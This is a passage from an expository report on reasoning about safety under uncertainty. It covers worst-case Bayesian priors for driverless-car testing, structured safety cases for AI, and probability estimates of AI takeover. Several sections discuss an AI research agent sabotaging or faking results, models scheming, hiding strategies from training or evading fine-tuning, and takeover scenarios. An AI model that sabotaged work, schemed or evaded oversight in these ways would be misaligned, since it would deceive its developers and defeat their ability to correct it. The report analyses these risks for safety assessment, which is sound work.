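Fatal crashes are rare enough for the prior to matter again. Human drivers would have about three in 271 million miles. Suppose a fleet had none over that distance. Under the worst prior, the assessor who started out 90% confident that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers would become 99.4% confident, and the one who started out 10% confident would reach only 67%.

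Even these figures assume that the cars stayed the same throughout, but companies keep updating the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted several models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which human drivers took over 528 times. After correction for past errors, most of the models gave about a 50% chance that the next takeover would come within 7,000 or 8,000 miles. They warn that even a model with an excellent record of predictions can't justify high confidence about the latest version, because an update may break the trend and the model's predictions would not reflect this until the next failure.

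A new version's own record is short. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles in the week after an update with no fatal crash. From that week alone, the 95% upper bound on the new version's fatality rate is 60 per 100 million miles, 55 times the human rate. At the same pace, the fleet would need over a year without another update to reach 275 million miles. To rely on miles driven by earlier versions, the company needs an argument that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Releasing the update to a few cars first limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but not from faults that only a rare event triggers.

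### Too pessimistic, or a prior by another name

Worst priors are commonly criticised for requiring too much testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much more testing they require for predictions of future use. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior with those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 demands without a failure.

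The worst-case answer can be harsher after a failure. If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however good the later record is. Salako and Muhammad consider it misguided to call this too conservative, since the evidence hasn't excluded the bad possibilities. The assessor can get a less pessimistic answer by defending more statements about the prior. As the ranges become narrower, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

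This reply works well for someone deciding whether a claim has been proved, but less well for someone choosing between two risky options, such as keeping human drivers or replacing them. Refusing to deploy a safer car because the worst prior gives a discouraging result also leads to deaths. Nobody actually believes the two-point prior, as Salako and Muhammad acknowledge, and a different question has a different worst prior.

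The opposite complaint is that the method only moves the choice of prior into the constraints. For driverless cars this is largely true. The assessor who needs just 69 million miles starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the miles only raise confidence in a much weaker claim from 90% to 95%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure. No record of that length could have established the initial 90% confidence, and Zhao and colleagues say that justifying such strong prior beliefs is an unsolved problem.

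The developer's history is one possible source for the prior. If n earlier products made in the same way all met the target, and one starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. Eight successes would justify 90%. But someone must have verified that all eight met the target, which testing can hardly do, and the new product must resemble them.

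Zhao and colleagues place more hope in a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that can stop the car safely. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, so the initial confidence can rest on something other than mileage. But the system covers only the dangers its designers equipped it to detect, and one built to prevent collisions might not keep a car off a closed road.

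The constraints are nonetheless easier to examine than a complete prior. Two assessors who disagree about the cars can see that they differ over one number, 90% or 10%, and can ask what evidence supports each value. With a conventional prior, the shape of the curve also affects the answer, often by a factor of hundreds or more, and the assessors may not have noticed that they chose it.

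## Safety cases and the confidence placed in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Test results and operating records are part of the argument for releasing a system, but someone also has to show that the tests resemble actual use, that they covered the dangers that matter, and that the system has not changed since the tests.

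### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a typical safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of attack". Evidence establishes facts, usually through tests or other data. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. The writer keeps dividing claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

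Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the AI down. These claims support the seven-day claim only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the case has to state that too. The evidence for a fast shutdown is a successful drill. A reviewer might object that the developer would not follow its own procedure under pressure, which is the kind of objection safety engineers call a defeater.

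A safety case can involve probability in two ways. The claim itself may include a probability, for example that the chance of misuse causing over $1 billion of damage is at most 1 in 1,000. The second is the confidence that the argument supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that placed in a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95% confident in this one. A developer can often increase confidence in a safety case by making a weaker claim.

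That confidence is harder to justify for AI than in traditional engineering. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that when a company uses another firm's model, the model may change without notice.

### A case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

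The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a human, or a model that simulates one, decides who won. The hope is that a good opponent will expose errors that a human would miss. The case has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
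3. Training continues during deployment and keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

| Claim | Averaged over | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium | nothing | this particular model |
| 2. Error rate after training | questions | every approximate equilibrium |
| 3. Error rate in use | actions | the whole deployment |
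| 4. No unacceptable outcome | nothing | every way the errors could fall |

The fourth claim is a worst-case claim because nobody can tell where the human judges will be fooled. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. They then argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are errors, and sabotage requires 30 errors in a run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 2 in 10 million. But if the 1% is only an average across runs, the agent could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and make 30 errors in the third. The safety case therefore holds only if the error limit applies to every run and the resets work, so that errors can't build up from one run to the next.

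The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do much damage. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. The total loss is then of order ρk√T + ρε′T. For a million decisions, a delay of 100 and an ε′ of 1%, that is about 110,000ρ, ignoring constants. A company may be able to absorb this if ρ is the loss from a spoiled experiment, but if ρ is a catastrophe, the bound allows about 110,000 catastrophes.

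In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails because a single error can cause serious harm. The third also fails, because retraining happens only after the harm is done. Developers would need a guarantee that the agent will not behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying the training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think the remaining errors may be minor, because human judges may be less likely to miss severe ones. If so, the average would be better evidence about the worst case than it seems. They are "far from confident" in either idea.

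Even the low-stakes case has large gaps. A model might avoid trying a strategy in training so that training never reinforces it, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Systematic mistakes by the judges will not average out over training, as random ones should. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### The Scientist AI predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues make a Bayesian safety argument for the predictor in the Scientist AI proposal. They train it to match the posterior, given a fixed dataset and a prior over causal models of the world. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The argument assumes realizability.

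Training must also never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Finally, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The exact posterior is the judge of this. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

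1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's parameters are random.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band.
4. At any step of training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R. The overall probability of having a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R.

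If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This is an average over the randomness of training, but the limits on R and C have to hold in every band.

The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

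They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the figure could be far higher, because a single mistaken belief, such as that slow manipulation is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors in a band held that belief, R would be at least 1%. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the argument weakens if the training loss barely penalises the kind of error that causes harm.

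C should be small because training gives no signal that favours dangerous predictors. In one of the paper's examples, a number drifts left or right, and predictions about it influence where it goes. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Consequence invariance rules out many hidden goals, but not all. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but could not prove it correct.

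The theorem does not rely on realizability, so it would still hold if the prior were wrong. But a wrong prior would change what the theorem means, because the posterior determines which predictors count as dangerous. If the posterior gives a real hazard almost no weight, a predictor that brings it about may count as safe. The harm bound for the cautious guardrail avoids this kind of averaging by using the most alarming plausible hypothesis.

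The argument also depends on the exact posterior being safe behind its own guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues assume. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can accumulate across answers. If each of 10,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 0.1% and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

The paper excludes honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, manipulated training data, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the non-profit developing the design, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for hidden goals inside the predictor, but a more accurate predictor could be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

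### Ten premises at 99%

Suppose a safety case needs ten premises to be true, and its authors are 99% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Whether or not they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, the sum of the ten 1% chances, so the authors can be at least 90% confident in the whole set. They can't be more than 99% confident in it, even if the premises are either all true or all false.

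Such an argument can't support a claim that the total risk is one in a million. Even in the best case, there is a 1% chance that a premise is false, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. The system might still be safe then, but the argument would no longer give any reason to think so. To keep the chance of any premise being false to one in a million, without assuming anything about how the premises depend on one another, the chance of each being false would have to be no more than 1 in 10 million. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in a premise about how staff will behave under pressure.

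Barrett and colleagues encountered the problem with a much less demanding target of 95% confidence. Their fragment of the cyberattack case had seven parts, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They expect a complete case to be harder still.

They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is only 1%. With six, the chance that all are unsound is one in a million. But suppose all six assume that testers have found everything the model can do, and there is a 1% chance that this is false. Then there is at least a 1% chance that all six are unsound.

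### Numbers, defeaters and judgement

Numerical methods assign a probability to each basic claim and combine the probabilities as above, or with a more elaborate model of how the claims depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was to be valid. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

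The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on a set of test questions. Repeated runs also gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage, but agreement between runs of the same models shows only that the method is repeatable. The estimates also imply at most a 27% chance that none of the defeaters is valid, or about 0.03% if the defeaters are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove most of the defeaters.

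A high probability can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If someone was 95% confident in a claim before a test and is 96% confident afterwards, nearly all the confidence came from the prior. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far the evidence moved the probability. A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false but not if it were true, so repeating a similar test usually adds little.

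*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, introduced a method that relies mainly on searching for defeaters, or objections to the safety case. The people writing the case first build an argument whose steps are as close to strict logic as possible. Then they and outside reviewers look for objections and try to answer each one. Finally, they assess any remaining doubts and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The aim is to challenge the argument so thoroughly that no credible doubt could change the decision.

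Assurance 2.0's treatment of defeaters resembles a worst-case rule. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. An improbable objection would barely change a numerical estimate, but here its low probability is not a reason to dismiss it. As with the minimax rule, the result depends on what people include, in this case the doubts they judge credible. Assurance 2.0 also offers numerical estimates, but Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them only for comparing arguments or finding weak points.

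Some approaches rely on qualitative judgement throughout. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers work on the defeaters until they judge them insignificant, and may then describe their confidence as "adequate". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a compromise in which practitioners report how many defeaters they have resolved, such as 9 out of 10. The count doesn't show whether the tenth is trivial or fatal, and a more thorough search for defeaters can make the same case look worse.

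Many practitioners distrust numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. They also cite a review finding that supporters of the methods seldom tested them and that some methods gave implausible results.

### An outside review of a published case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the case, a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case using Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months.

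The reviewers concentrated on the premise that causing severe harm requires stealth on par with the most skilled humans. DeepMind had supported it by arguing that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing such harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it over $460 million. Neither required any stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks.

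The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion. The reviewers had to supply this definition because the safety case had none. The safety case also did not make clear which employees would use the model or what tools the model would have.

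*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies more on oversight. Its list of defeaters includes the possibility that an AI, even one with poor stealth, acts faster than its overseers can respond. The list also includes the case's own target of 1 in 10,000, because nobody had derived the figure or assessed the confidence behind it.

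### Open assumptions or false precision

The review illustrates the main argument for safety cases. DeepMind had published its premises, so outsiders could identify a doubtful one and look for counterexamples, which a benchmark score would not have let them do. Barrett and colleagues report a similar benefit in missile defence, where outside reviewers of a system discovered a risk of accidental launch.

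Critics reply that a developer writing a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion. Confirmation bias may lead the developer to choose tests the model is likely to pass and to interpret ambiguous results favourably. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI developers tend to write the case after building the system. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Numbers can make a biased case more persuasive, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording why reviewers raised or dismissed each defeater, how serious it is and what assumptions they made.

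Barrett and colleagues compare the remedy to a trial, where a defence lawyer and a prosecutor are biased in opposite directions. For this to work, both sides need access to the evidence. DeepMind's reviewers had little contact with the company and saw no description of the complete system or analysis of its hazards. The developer can also choose whether to publish a case.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to obtain reliable probabilities, but trying to do so exposed weaknesses in the safety case. Similarly, the members of the DeepMind review who tried to measure the strength of the evidence found the exercise valuable but the resulting figures not directly useful. These experiences support attempting the calculation, but not basing a release decision on the result.

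### Holding research to a worst-case standard

A safety case also depends on the research it cites. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that researchers measure progress in alignment mostly by average performance, which hides failures that occur when values conflict or a request is ambiguous. Navaie goes further and argues for holding alignment research to worst-case standards. Most AI research has to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that nothing will make the system do certain things, so the few failures in a test are more informative than the many successes.

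Navaie also separates this from the question of averages. Researchers can look for dangerous behaviour but report only the average result of their attacks, or study the worst case but report only the successes. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims, including independent verification.

The code does not require proof that a system is safe. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove this for a general-purpose system, and compares the code to the standards for clinical trials, which make claims about a drug easier to check without removing all risk. A worst-case standard of this kind applies to how researchers look for failures and report them, so a paper can meet it without making a guarantee that covers every input.

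In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for such practices. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie coded it alone, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of papers with independent verification is only 28%.

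## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

A safety case covers one system in one use. In debates about whether to build more powerful AI, people more often cite a single number, such as a 10% risk that AI systems will take over from humans. That number is a prior-averaged estimate, but both the prior and the risk under each hypothesis are judgements, because nobody has a record of comparable cases to calculate them from.

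Two forecasters can both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% for very different reasons. One may think a takeover is almost certain if advanced AI systems have goals of their own, and that there is a 10% chance they will. Another may think the risk is 10% whatever their goals turn out to be. Research into AI goals could move the first forecaster's estimate close to 0% or 100%, but it would barely affect the second's.

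Events can't easily show which forecasts of AI catastrophe are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI takeover next year at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a takeover would favour the second forecaster by only 1.11 to 1 (99.9% divided by 90%), so someone who had given the two forecasters equal weight would now give the first 47% and the second 53%. A takeover would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late. Data on past harm don't help much either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

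### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting methods) estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider it the best exercise of its kind but argue against using its results. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites another study in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

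Some of the most widely reported recent estimates come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave several estimates in November. He began a lecture in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he gave a one-year figure in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

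| Who and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, late 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" within a decade | more than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
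| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

These estimates cover different outcomes. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave people alive. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, Christiano predicts that AI will probably kill most of us, but the article quotes him making a weaker claim.

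The coin-flip estimate is also conditional on development continuing at full speed. An overall estimate requires the chance of that happening and the risk if it doesn't. If those were 60% and 20%, for example, the overall three-year risk would be 38%. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) states the condition differently, as AI companies failing to take proactive steps.

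An estimate of takeover risk also leaves out other catastrophes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give people to make devastating technologies, such as engineered viruses. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also thinks well-informed people disagree mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions, or different priors in this report's terms. Lohn reports a similar split in the 250-fold case, where the concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

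Researchers' opinions about policy are a poor guide to how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

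### What pooling does

Suppose half of a panel puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% and the other half puts it at 0.1%. The mean is about 25%, and the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two figures, is about 2.2%. Neither matches any panellist's estimate. The median depends on the exact makeup of the panel, since one extra sceptic would make it 0.1% and one extra pessimist would make it 50%.

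The arithmetic mean makes sense if one half of the panel is right and each half is equally likely to be the right one. The geometric mean makes sense if all the panel members are judging the same evidence and their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other estimates are.

A similar choice arises within one person's estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is independently either 100% or 1%, with even odds. The average risk is 25.5%, yet in three of the four combinations it is 1% or less. That is a good reason to find out which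 combination is true, but someone who has to decide before finding out still faces a 25.5% chance of catastrophe.

Lohn would ask experts for more than a probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, you might put the probability of a star at 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

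With this method, an estimate of 25% could mean 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of no catastrophe. It could also mean 0.1% certainty of catastrophe and 0.3% certainty of none, with the remaining 99.6% unknown, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two certainties. Lohn shows that the concerned group and the sceptics could have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against it is.

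Combining experts' estimates remains difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither has any evidence against it and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 32%. If instead the first is 85% sure there will be no catastrophe and the second is 80% sure, a standard rule gives only 4.2%, because it treats each expert as bringing new evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. But experts on AI risk have often read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average. The ordinary probability version of this method gives about 3% for the divided panel above. Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

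### An estimate whose argument may be flawed

Very low estimates have a problem of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

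Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is therefore about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

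A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

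Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into the same material. Physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year.

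Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the risk given a flaw has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for so low a figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists involved spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^(−40). A one-in-a-million chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-million risk given a flaw would raise that to 10^(−12).

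Independent arguments reduce the problem. CERN's physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the collider would be harmless, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop. Any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

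One objection is that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If the method would revise a stated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, but has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

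The formula has less effect on an estimate of 10%, and can raise or lower it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument behind the estimate is bad. The total is then 7.3% if the risk given a bad argument is 1%, and 16% if that risk is 30%. The formula is most useful against claims that an AI system is extremely safe.

### Counting possible goals

The dispute over "scheming" shows how much a prior can contribute to an estimate. A scheming model behaves well in training only to gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance that training produces such a model at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of scheming. One of his reasons was a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model a motive to behave well in training, while only a few goals are ones its developers intended. Carlsmith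 did not treat every goal as equally likely, but he thought that the existence of so many goals that lead to scheming was a reason to give scheming substantial weight.

If 1,000 possible goals would all produce good behaviour in training, and 990 of them lead to scheming, a uniform prior over goals makes the chance of scheming 99%. The same goals can also be sorted into three types: the model wants what its developers intended, it wants high scores in training, or it schemes. A uniform prior over types makes the chance 33%. Observing good behaviour in training changes neither estimate, because it is equally likely under every goal, so the conclusion depends entirely on how someone chose to divide up the possibilities.

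In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the related objection that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. There are about a million ways to answer 20 new yes-or-no questions, and only one is entirely right. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit its data, a network would almost never get all 20 right. Real networks often do, so a uniform count of functions is a bad guide to what training produces.

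Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count the settings of a network's parameters, or give simpler programs more weight. Both methods are compatible with good generalisation, but defenders then need evidence about training to show that goals that lead to scheming are still common under the new weighting. Buck Shlegeris makes a similar point, that what matters is how common bad models are. The objection to the counting argument removes one argument for a high probability of scheming, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

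### Risk models and thresholds

Some researchers want to replace one-off guesses with estimates that a system updates as it monitors an AI in use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. This total has to stay within a budget, which they divide among the AI's data, hardware and model. Their method works in a cycle:

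1. Predict how the AI will interact with its environment.
2. Measure how far its actual behaviour differs from the prediction.
3. Infer which component best explains the difference, starting from a prior for each.
4. Update the risk estimates and restrict the use of risky components.

Banerjee and Raju prove that, under stated assumptions, the method keeps risk within the budget. But the method has no direct measurements of the probabilities or the harm, so someone has to calibrate its ratings against real harm. A fault that leaves no trace in ordinary behaviour would provide no data for calibration or updating.

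Under a budget for expected harm, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people also counts the same as the certain death of 1,000. People who consider the first much worse need a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe, like the target of 1 in 10,000 in Google DeepMind's safety case. Christiano's one-year estimate for the world as a whole is about 1,000 times that target. The two figures cover different things, but the gap suggests that a strict threshold would settle little while people disagree about which estimates to compare with it.

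A threshold also depends on who supplies the inputs. The independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. A developer that underestimates the pace of progress may also expect its models to reach a dangerous level of ability later than they will.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster could justify such a number in three ways, and they think all three fail. Past frequencies don't help, because no past event is similar enough. There is also no reliable theory for deriving the risk, whereas scientists can use physics and data from thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. The third way is personal judgement, but the tournament's estimates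 differed by a factor of 100 or more.

A forecaster's good track record does not show that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. In a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while another is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare risk without anyone noticing. They suspect that many forecasters do, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field.

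They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't one. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think doing so would probably increase the risk.

Critics reply that the claim that restrictions would make the risk worse is itself an uncertain forecast, and that it is hard to be confident in it if nobody can estimate the risk. They add that words such as "negligible" also express probabilities, only more vaguely, and that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned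 against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about how people will respond. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, the chance of a collision might be low only because people would try to deflect it, so the low figure would not be a reason to skip the deflection. Policymakers therefore need separate estimates of the risk with and without a given policy. The commenter doubts that anyone can define the no-policy case for AI, because companies also make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

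### Three ways to decide

How much these disagreements matter depends on the options. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units. Carrying on as before costs nothing extra. Safeguards cost 5 units and halve the risk, and a long pause costs 60 and cuts it by 90%. The expected losses, including these costs, are:

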